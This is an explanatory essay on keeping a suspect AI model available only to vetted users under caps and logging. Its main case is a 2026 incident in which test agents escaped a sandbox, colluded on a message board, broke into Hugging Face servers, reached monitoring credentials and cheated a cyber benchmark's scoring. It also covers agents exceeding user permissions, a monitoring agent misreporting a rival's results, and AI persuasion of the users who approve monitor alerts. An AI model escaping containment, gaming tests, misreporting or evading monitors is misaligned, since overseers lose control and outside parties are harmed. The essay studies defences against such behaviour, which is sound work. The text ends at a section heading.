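# Restricting a suspect AI model to vetted users and structured access

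## What it means to restrict a suspect model

Restricting a suspect AI model means keeping it in service for a small group of checked users, with usage caps and logging, while its developer finds out whether something is wrong with it. The simpler alternatives are to leave the model open to every customer or withdraw it from all of them. Restriction stopped being a purely theoretical option in 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

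A model here is a large AI program of the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its weights are the numbers, learned in training, that it uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. A model can also work as an agent, which carries out tasks by acting on computers (editing files, running code, using the web) as well as answering in text. What an agent can read, change or run depends on the user's privileges, meaning the access that the user's accounts and permissions give it.

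### Misalignment and suspicion

A model is misaligned when it pursues aims or takes actions that its developer and users did not intend and would not approve. Some writers would treat aims and actions separately. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a 2026 paper that compares common definitions, cites Richard Ngo and Adam Bales for the view that misalignment is a property of goals, and Joe Carlsmith for the view that misaligned behaviour is unintended behaviour arising from a problem with the system's objectives. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define misalignment more broadly as a propensity to act against human intentions, values or norms. The difference matters in practice to a developer making a decision, because staff can find behaviour in a log but have to infer a goal.

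A harmful action is also not proof of misalignment, because it may be a mistake. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind plan, give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Their example of misalignment is a model that gives confident answers that pass human checking, although it has the information that they are wrong. The cause of the mistake lies in the agent's surroundings, while the cause of misalignment lies in the model or its training, where an investigator could in principle detect it. This is hard in practice. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that methods for reading a model's internal workings were still uncommon and had not been shown to be competitive with other tests.

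A developer can have a record of a model's alarming actions but no quick way to tell what caused them. A suspect model is one for which the evidence of misalignment is serious but not yet settled. Its sibling models, which share much of its training or design, also fall under suspicion because they may share its faults.

### Structured access

Restricted access is a special case of structured access, which means letting people use a model through an interface the developer controls, without giving them the model itself. The term comes from Shevlane's book chapter *Structured Access* (2022). AI researchers were then debating "publication norms", or which models and code to publish and which to hold back. Shevlane argued that this choice was too blunt. A model is information that people can copy and alter, but they can also use it as a tool without seeing how it is built.

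The chapter gives the example of DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers worried about its offensive output, so they released it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could generate nothing unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. No choice of which parts to withhold would have stopped the bad uses while allowing the good ones. Structured access gives the developer more ways to control how the model is used.

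Shevlane divided the controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the software or apply them through procedures. For example, it can reject applicants who want a language model for medical diagnosis instead of removing medical text from the training data. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining or rebuilding the model. OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. Approved users accessed it through an API, developers needed permission to build products on it, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who broke the rules.

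Structured access was meant to keep dangerous capabilities from being widely available while preserving safe uses. Shevlane's definition covers harm that the user never intended, but most of the examples concern people who would misuse a working tool, such as for spam or mass disinformation. One argument for structured access applies unchanged to a suspect model. In a shorter piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects structured access to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects become apparent, they are already irreversible. A developer that still controls the interface can withdraw or narrow access once the harm becomes apparent.

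Shevlane raises the objection that restricting access concentrates power in the developer. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, and that publishing a model gives each user freedom without giving users any collective say over the technology. This seems right, but the objection is stronger for a suspect model, because a company deciding alone would be judging evidence against its own product.

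### Checks, caps and access for study

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, a term from banking, are used to decide who gets access. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) describes such a scheme as a duty on businesses to verify their clients' identities before supplying certain goods or services. The paper proposed one for companies that rent out computing power. Applied to a model, the checks establish who a user is, whom they act for and what they will use the model for. A vetted user is a person or organisation that has passed these checks and received access.

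A rate limit caps how much anyone may use a model in a given time. Shevlane mentions quotas partly as a defence against copying, because a customer who can send unlimited queries can train an imitation on the answers. For a suspect model, the purpose is instead to limit how much the model can do before somebody notices.

Research-only access lets people study a model but not use its work. Shevlane suggested giving researchers special logins that would let them see deeper into a model than paying customers can, and letting outsiders submit an analysis tool to the developer, who runs it on the model and returns only the results. More recently, Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, proposed making auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults) a separate access class.

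Companies have since adopted parts of this, unevenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework that promises caps on requests and KYC screening for users "with high output needs", but gives the framework 0% for proof that its containment measures would be sufficient. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes platforms that, in everyday practice, authenticate each customer's account and keep request logs traceable to it, and distinguishes this from full KYC. A developer that has to restrict a model at short notice will therefore probably already have accounts and logs, but will have to add the questions about identity and purpose.

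### The five deployment corrections

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes what a developer can do about a model already in service. Its list of countermeasures draws heavily on an appendix about deployment safety controls in another 2023 paper, by Shevlane and other researchers. *Deployment corrections* takes its approach from incident response in cybersecurity, where teams prepare countermeasures before they need them. It sorts its countermeasures, which it calls deployment corrections, into five kinds.

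| Correction | Examples | Place in restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking named users; keeping an allowlist | Central: everyone off the allowlist loses access |
| Limits on frequency | Caps on prompts, on the model's calls to other software, on end users, on applications | Included, as rate limits |
| Limits on capabilities | Filtering outputs, shortening the model's working memory, removing fine-tuning, limiting autonomy | Optional addition |
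| Limits on use cases | Ruling out high-stakes applications; cutting off web browsing and other tools | Usual condition of access |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market, cutting its power, destroying it, barring its return without independent review | The alternative |

The allowlist is the list of users who keep access when everyone else loses it. O'Brien and colleagues note that the developer can draw up the list when first deploying the model or impose it later. They expected developers to combine corrections to fit the case, and restricted access is one such combination. It includes an allowlist, rate limits and usually some limits on use, along with logging, which they treat separately as part of monitoring.

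Frequency limits can cap the prompts users send or the calls a model makes to other software. A cap on prompts restrains the users, but an agent can still make a great many calls in response to one prompt. When the developer is worried about the model itself, the cap on calls is surely more important, because it restrains the model.

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described a range of options for any risky model, from unrestricted deployment through deployment with safeguards to no deployment. Restricted access is one of the stricter forms of deployment with safeguards. Withdrawal is stricter, because it ends all outside use, though the developer's own staff can still run the model. Quarantine is stricter still, because the developer deactivates the model and locks the weights away so that even its own researchers cannot run it. Quarantine is less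 strict than the destruction that O'Brien and colleagues include under shutdown, because the developer can still reverse it.

The idea began in these works from 2022 and 2023, but they are poor evidence of what companies do today. *Deployment corrections* uses invented scenarios and says there was not yet evidence that models could devise sophisticated cyberattacks on their own.

### When the model is the threat

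Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, where the user is the adversary and the model is a tool, from misalignment, where the AI is the adversary. They list restricting access to vetted users among the measures against misuse. It works there because admitting fewer people, and checking each of them, lets in fewer malicious users.

Their plan against misalignment also includes access control, but there the term means limiting what the model can reach rather than who can use it. They treat the model as an untrusted insider. Restricting a suspect model to vetted users applies a misuse measure to a misalignment problem. The vetted users may all have good intentions, and a misaligned model might still cause harm through them. If a hospital's IT department passes every identity check, the developer has good reason to think that the department means well, but has learned nothing about the model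 that the department will connect to its patient records.

O'Brien and colleagues make part of this point in passing, remarking that severe harm "can arise even from proper use by an authorized (allowlisted) user". Their examples are a model that proves unreliable or insecure in critical infrastructure and one that interacts dangerously with other autonomous agents. They also work through the problem in one of their scenarios.

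In it, a user makes an honest request for a newly released model to develop a universal antiviral drug. The copy working on the task needs more computing power, so it breaks into the channel that carries other customers' requests, replaces those requests with pieces of its own problem, and reads the answers. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of requests to the model get unrelated replies, and an hour later about 30% do. An automatic limit then cuts off everyone except a small allowlist of essential users, but about 15% of their requests still get unrelated replies. By five o'clock the security team has studied the replies, confirmed with a few customers that they never sent the requests being answered, and concluded that someone has hacked the system. The team shuts the model down without waiting for the chief executive to wake up. It establishes only afterwards that the model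 did the hacking, and the company then declines to fall back on any earlier model until it knows whether that model could do the same.

Complaints from honest users are a weak signal when people don't see most of the model's work. In the scenario, the automatic limit fires when users mark 3% of replies as unsatisfactory, but only about one unrelated reply in ten reaches a person who could mark it, because other software consumes the rest. Although the scenario doesn't mention it, this means that even if people marked every bad reply they saw, the limit would fire only once about 30% of all replies were bad.

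An invented story can't show how often any of this would happen, but it does show what an allowlist can and can't be expected to do about a fault in the model. The restriction cut the number of requests the model could hijack and left the company with only a handful of customers, whom it could call and question, and this helped the team work out what was going on. It did not stop the model from misbehaving toward those customers. Vetting also keeps some of its original value, because the two threats can combine. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its weights, and a vetted user base contains fewer such people.

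Deciding who belongs on the list is harder. In another scenario, O'Brien and colleagues exempt safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies, from a new cap on prompts because an interruption would hurt them most. That exemption makes sense when the threat is malicious outsiders, but if the model itself is the danger, it may be able to do the most damage through these same customers.

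### Why the weights must stay behind an interface

Every part of the measure depends on requests passing through a point that the developer controls. According to Toh and Jain, a company that hosts its own model can monitor use, impose rate limits, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model after release. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. O'Brien and colleagues exclude openly released models from their framework because they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable there.

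Shevlane argued in 2022 that releasing a model even to a select group is insecure, because the developer cannot take it back and recipients can pass it on. A developer could in theory ship the model with a licence key that expires, to regain some power to revoke access. But Shevlane judged such schemes less secure than hosting the model, and they don't let the developer see directly how people use it.

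Bengio and colleagues reach the same conclusion about models already published. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users, but copies survive on private machines and other sites. The usual worry is that malicious people will strip the safeguards from these copies. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an openly released Meta model, for under $200 of computing. A misaligned model can be dangerous even without such tampering, because honest companies that have built the published version into their products inherit its flaws. The developer can issue a correction but can't make anyone install it.

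A model may also be only partly behind an interface. A business partner or cloud company may hold its own copy of the weights, and the developer can then restrict that copy only if a contract obliges the holder to comply. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want developers to settle such terms in advance. The developer could not restrict a stolen copy, or one that the model had made of itself on outside machines. O'Brien and colleagues called such self-copying hypothetical in 2023, but it is directly relevant to a model whose aims are in doubt.

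## Deciding between monitoring, restriction and withdrawal

A developer with a suspect model can monitor it more closely, restrict it or withdraw it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering outputs, and a high one for shutdown, but they leave the exact thresholds to developers and further research. Working through six questions can help a developer set them.

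| Question | Points to monitoring | Points to restriction | Points to withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence? | Scattered reports, cause unknown | Logs show repeated acts outside the model's instructions | Investigators have traced such acts to the model itself |
| How bad is the worst plausible act? | The user can undo it | Serious, but confined to the user's own systems | It could reach third parties or be irreversible |
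| Does the fault appear in normal use? | Only in tests with safeguards off | In normal use, rarely | In normal use, despite safeguards |
| Can the developer fix it? | Yes, within days | Probably, but it will take time | No known fix |
| Who depends on the model? | Many users with no substitute | A few essential users with no substitute | Few users, or users who can switch |
| Do sibling models share the fault? | Tests of siblings find no sign of it | Yes, so essential users have no safe substitute | No, so a sibling can take over |

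The answers will rarely all fall in one column. The first two matter most and should be weighed together, since weak evidence of a catastrophic fault can justify stronger action than strong evidence of a trivial one. If many people depend heavily on a model, that is a reason to restrict it rather than withdraw it, but a poor reason to do nothing, because those people are also the most exposed to any fault. In July 2026 OpenAI faced these questions about two models at once and treated the models very differently.

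### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must break into a program through a specific flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. It also switched off the filters that stop its public models from assisting cyberattacks, so that it could measure the models' full ability.

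Agents that should have been working alone contacted one another and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI found out only about a week later. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

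About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to carry out. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined their behaviour with the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents already had a way to produce the flags by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could make the cheating look genuine.

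Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. OpenAI calls it Internal Model 1 (IM1), and METR calls it HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) dates Sol's general release to 9 July, two days before the break-in.

OpenAI quarantined IM1. By 23 July it had stopped work with the whole model family and blocked access to the weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of IM1 and models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) announced that the company had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access".

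Sol stayed on public sale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), paying ChatGPT subscribers received an updated Sol on 6 August, while the July version remained in use in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, the company's coding agent.

### How strong the evidence was, and how bad the worst act could be

The evidence that both models had gone beyond their instructions was strong. According to METR, the instructions made clear that agents should use only the specified flaw. In some of their long written reasoning, the agents described the attack as probably unauthorised before continuing. METR wrote that Sol had cooperated in "activity it knew to be unwanted and out of scope". This behaviour is hard to explain as a mistake caused by a lack of information.

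But the same records show why a developer should not judge a model on a handful of runs. Some agents read the others' messages, called the attack unethical and refused to join. A developer who sampled only those runs would have concluded that the models were sound.

Customers' complaints about Sol were much weaker evidence. In mid-July, several users posted that it had deleted their files, and one said it had deleted a company's live database. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (The Indian Express, 2026) cautioned that no reliable statistics linked these losses to a fault in the model. On their own, such posts would justify little more than closer monitoring, but they deserve more weight when logs show the same model overstepping its instructions.

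OpenAI had underestimated what Sol might take part in. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published on release day, rated Sol's cyber capability as High, one level below the top. In testing, Sol had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Within days, a Sol agent was running code on a Hugging Face production server. It had reproduced an attack that another agent worked out, and its attempts to get further failed, so the rating was not simply wrong. But the rating described a model working alone, and the worst a model could plausibly do also depends on what it can get from other agents.

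IM1's agents did far more, carrying out most of the break-in and gaining full control of at least one Hugging Face machine. Agents in OpenAI's tests later attacked the company's own systems. Axios reported that they could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. More monitoring is surely not a sufficient response once a model can plausibly access the monitoring system.

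### Whether the fault appears in normal use

OpenAI's accounts of the incident offer two main grounds for treating the models differently. First, IM1 drove the attack and was never meant for release. Second, the Sol agents in the test ran without the public version's protections: classifiers that block dangerous requests, a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before the user's), and auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

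After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. It reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that this tendency can fall more than 100-fold with the system prompt and harness that ChatGPT uses in production. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. OpenAI also ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

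This is evidence in Sol's favour. Customers use the whole system rather than the bare model, and if the system removes nearly all the danger, withdrawing it would hurt many people for a small gain in safety.

The 100-fold figure is still a weak foundation for the decision:

- It describes how far the tendency "can" fall, which may be the best result rather than the typical one. OpenAI reported it without the underlying rates and without naming the model it had tested.
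- OpenAI's technical report credits the fall to the ChatGPT harness in one passage and to the Codex harness in another, where it calls the experiments preliminary. The difference matters because Codex is built to act on computers.
- Nobody outside the company has confirmed it in the published investigation. OpenAI's safeguards were outside the scope that METR and Redwood agreed with it.
- It may not carry over to every customer. OpenAI recommends auto-review to Codex users, which suggests that some work without it, and a business that builds its own agent on the API supplies its own harness.

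Even if the figure is accurate, a 100-fold cut in the number of attackers would have left seven of the 700 agents. Seven would probably have achieved much less, since METR found that the agents reached milestones together that none could have reached alone. But the message board they used began with a single agent asking for help, and a publicly sold agent runs far more often than one in a test, so there are more chances for one to do the same.

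My main doubt would concern the mechanism, if the figure rests largely on the system prompt.

A system prompt works only if the suspect model follows it. The agents in the incident already had an instruction to use only the specified flaw, but METR found that they discussed this constraint at length and went to great effort to get around it. Classifiers and auto-review are stronger protection because they don't depend on the model's cooperation.

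OpenAI called the incident an outlier, produced by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. But customers also set tasks that are impossible because a file is missing or a link is dead. During a training run in May, an OpenAI agent working on a spreadsheet tried to break through its restrictions because it could not open the documents the task referred to.

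A milder form of the fault does appear in Sol's ordinary work. The system card acknowledged that Sol goes beyond what users intend more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, though at low absolute rates. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* calculated that in about one in 400 coding tasks drawn from OpenAI's own staff, Sol did something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service.

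Outside testers had seen something similar before the release. METR (2026) found that its estimate of the length of task Sol could complete half the time depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Transformer reported that the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. So although the break-in was specific to test conditions, Sol's habit of exceeding permission is not. On this question, the evidence supports restricting Sol, at least when it works as an agent.

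### Whether the developer can fix it, and whether siblings share it

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment, which stops an incident from spreading, from remediation, which removes its cause. Adding a system prompt or a filter is containment. The cause in this case was at least partly in training. OpenAI found that models had earned rewards for exploiting weaknesses in their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and that this behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to IM1.

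Removing a learned habit from a model takes further training, then tests to confirm that the habit is gone and that nothing worse has replaced it. In late August OpenAI was still expanding the training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. It had also paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run remained on hold. So in July it could contain the fault but had no proven fix. That favours restriction over monitoring, because a developer in that position needs time to develop and test one.

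The response may have to cover more than the suspect model, because related models may share its problem. For IM1, OpenAI stopped the whole family and the models derived from it. Even so, on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the family, six days after recording the family's work as shut down. A developer needs a complete list of related models, including rarely used versions, before an emergency.

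The behaviour also occurred in more than one model family. On 19 July a different internal model, related to OpenAI's forthcoming Astra, found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to an internal system. OpenAI also found that several of its models had, in rare cases, learned during training to communicate through channels they were not meant to use.

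It is less clear how closely IM1 and Sol are related. OpenAI described them as comparable in scale. METR noted that its remit did not cover whether IM1 might have contributed indirectly to public models, for example by generating their training data. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O’Brien, 2026) suggested that the US Congress ask whether OpenAI was using the same versions of the models internally for other purposes. Without answers, an outsider can't tell whether quarantining IM1 dealt with the fault or only with the model that showed it most strongly.

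Faults in sibling models also limit what customers can switch to. An older model from the same developer is a safe substitute only if it doesn't have the same fault. A competitor's model may be no better. Axios reported that in the weeks after the incident, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing.

### What withdrawal costs

Withdrawing a model breaks the services customers have built on it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries this could cause serious economic harm or even deaths. They recommend that developers arrange substitutes in advance, contact safety-critical customers first, and write exceptions into contracts that guarantee minimum uptime. Without those exceptions, developers face contractual pressure to put a dangerous model back into service.

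Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive the longer it has been available. O'Brien and colleagues cite two models that were withdrawn early, when few people relied on them: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, after three days. Sol had been on general release for 12 days when OpenAI disclosed the incident, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already described the model's growth as "insane". Withdrawing Sol would have been much less disruptive if OpenAI had noticed the break-in as it happened.

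Restriction and withdrawal can also hurt defenders. Covino and colleagues note that Hugging Face said restrictions on leading commercial models hampered its defence during the attack. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to OpenAI's cyber capabilities. Withdrawing a model that is good at finding security flaws takes it away from the people who fix them, while attackers may have other tools.

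Withdrawal also cuts off evidence, because a model that nobody outside the company uses produces no further record of how it behaves in ordinary work, where rare faults show up. Quarantine rules out new experiments as well. Researchers can still read IM1's logs, but while the quarantine lasts they can't run the model under the production setup to see whether its behaviour changes.

A cautious company that withdraws its model also loses customers to less cautious rivals. Those rivals can benefit quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic took its Fable 5 model offline under a US export control directive. Fable 5 had led the main benchmarks for three days, and its removal left OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the best model available, according to The Next Web's *Fable 5 was beating GPT 5.5 on every major benchmark*. Anthropic was following a government order rather than responding to misalignment, but a voluntary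 withdrawal would have the same effect on rivals.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could share such losses through a mutual insurance fund, as shipowners do. The fund would help with financial losses, though probably not with lost market position.

### What stopping short can miss

A suspect model left in service may do harm while the developer investigates. The Hugging Face incident gives two more specific reasons for caution, one about restriction and one about monitoring.

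No outside user took part. OpenAI set the tasks, its staff started the test, and the agents chose the target, so vetting customers would not have prevented any of it. IM1 was already available to only a handful of employees, which left little room to restrict its users further. The limits on what the model could reach failed. A developer that restricts a model's users without also restricting its reach may overestimate how safe it is.

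Monitoring had meanwhile produced several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw agents on the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared internal service, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They closed the weaknesses they had identified, and cyber testing resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet.

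According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July alert did not know about the message board or understand its significance. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and writes "should have" in its shorter public account. The responders treated the episode as a software fault, repaired it, and let the models return to the same kind of test.

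A developer that chooses monitoring should decide beforehand which finding would lead it to restrict access. Otherwise staff can close each warning as a separate incident without considering what the warnings mean together. OpenAI has adopted rules that require staff to pause an activity if they can't quickly rule out a severe alert.

Outsiders have little power to correct a developer that does too little. Covino and colleagues judge that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the laws of California, Illinois and New York, so the public depended on voluntary disclosure. In September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme, with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. The scheme is useful, but OpenAI still decides what to investigate.

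### The case for each response

The case for monitoring is strongest when the worst thing the model could plausibly do is reversible and the protections work independently of the model. Wide use then produces evidence that a small group of vetted users might never generate, and customers avoid the disruption of a false alarm. This seems a reasonable argument for keeping Sol available as a chatbot, where it mostly produces text for a person to read.

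It is less convincing for Sol as an agent. OpenAI had strong evidence that the agent overstepped, although the fault was mild in normal use. No outsider had tested the safeguards for this purpose, and there was no proven cure. Restriction would have given OpenAI time to settle these points while essential users kept working. It was also practical, because OpenAI had recently offered GPT-5.6 to some customers and not others when it released the model in stages at the US government's request. A developer can leave chat open while limiting the agent to vetted users with narrow permissions.

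The argument for withdrawal starts with models that repeatedly try to get around controls. The essay *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* compares such a model to a person who keeps trying to circumvent the system, and concludes that the developer should lock it out permanently, with rare exceptions. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can retrain and retest a model in ways an employer can't with a person. The essay also approves of OpenAI's decision to pause another model, even internally, until it could reduce the problem. But the underlying point is sound, because restricted access consists of controls and is therefore a poor answer to a model known to defeat them.

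Even withdrawing IM1 would have changed nothing, because it had no outside users. Only quarantine could stop the people who were running it. Quarantine also had unusually small drawbacks, because no customer depended on IM1 and the main loss was to research.

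## How a misaligned model can act through honest users

Vetted users rely on a suspect model's answers, merge its code and let it act through their accounts. Each of these gives a misaligned model a different way to cause harm.

How much vetting helps depends partly on how often the model would have to misbehave. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes eight pathways by which sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 could contribute to a catastrophe. For each, it judges how often the model would have to act and how difficult the hardest step would be. Quietly doing poor work on safety research takes a great many simple acts, while planting a backdoor (a hidden way into a system) takes only a few, which are hard to hide. Restricting access removes most of a model's opportunities to misbehave, so it seriously hinders sabotage that needs many small acts but does much less to stop sabotage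 that needs one well-placed user.

### Faulty or slanted work

The simplest route is for the model to do bad work that the user accepts. Anthropic's examples include buggy code, fake data, unpromising lines of research and false answers to small questions, such as what is causing a bug. Each looks like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic thought Opus 4.6 was unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed to build a particular experiment or safeguard by selectively underperforming, because people still took part in all the critical work and reviewed it. The company expected this protection to weaken as it handed more of the work to models.

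Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe more deliberate sabotage in simulations where leading models, working as agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence later events. The scenarios were artificial, so they show that models can do this but not how often they do it in real use.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows how dependent even expert users can become on a suspect model. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens (short pieces of text) long. They could not read it all, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. These agents, which often managed other agents, used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators spot-checked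 the analysis but largely had to trust it.

The investigators found errors in this analysis that they had missed for some time, and expected that others remained. Sol often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable about deception. The investigators noticed no lies from Sol but were not confident that they would have caught them, so METR could not rule out that it had lied. They also worried that reading about agents colluding might have made Sol more likely to collude. They believed that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI.

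These users were about as good as a developer could hope for. They specialised in the misbehaviour of AI models, knew that Sol was implicated and understood that it might deceive them. Vetting would have confirmed all of this, but it would not have made Sol's analysis more reliable.

A model's work can also be slanted without any sign of a plan. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company, which trains AI models, let two coding agents compete for two weeks: OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7. They competed in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, on a track that rewards training a small language model in as few steps as possible. A Claude agent that monitored progress reported Claude's best result as 2,950 steps and Codex's as 3,027, although Codex had a run at 2,949. The monitor had left that run out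 because Codex had not formally committed it, but nobody had asked for committed runs only, and the same answer included other uncommitted ones. Claude also wrongly reported that Codex had never repeated its experiments with different random seeds, and admitted the mistake only when challenged.

Prime Intellect calls its observations on this "mostly vibe", and the errors may have been careless rather than self-serving. Its staff caught the errors because they had the raw logs and were already suspicious. Vetting can help if the developer admits only users who have the skill and records to check the model's work, and makes checking a condition of access. But users who still need a suspect model probably use it for work that is hard to do without it, and such work is often hard to check too.

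### Persuasion

A model that slants its work misleads the user about one task. A persuasive model could also change how much the user trusts it, or whether the user approves its next step.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A typical discussion lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for success. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

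Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Without those limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

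Knowing the subject gave people only limited protection from persuasion. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Vetted users can therefore still be persuaded even if they are all experts.

In these experiments, though, the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade, and the conversation was about nothing else. A misaligned model would probably have to be less obvious. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument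 moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an open argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues there is no evidence of the effect outside studies, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies can use the technology.

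This is reassuring about politics, but less so about work. The covert chatbot had to wait for its user to mention one economic policy, which may not have happened often. An engineer who asks an agent whether a change is safe has already raised a subject on which a misaligned model could do damage, and may ask many times a day. Frequency matters because the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Vetted users who work with a model daily would not go months between conversations with it.

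Some safeguards also rely on the user's judgement. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The company paused access to the model after it got around restrictions. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI added a monitor that can pause a suspicious session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The model could influence that decision with a persuasive explanation.

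Vetting makes it easier to warn users. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) randomly assigned some participants to see a general warning before a model tried to change their minds, and found that the warning gave some protection. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent also makes it less persuasive. In one version of that experiment, participants saw the chatbot's exact instructions before the chat began. A developer that only suspects its model can't disclose a hidden aim, because it doesn't know what the aim is or whether there is one. But it can give the general warning, and it's much easier to make sure that a few thousand vetted users have read it than millions of customers.

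### Actions taken with the user's privileges

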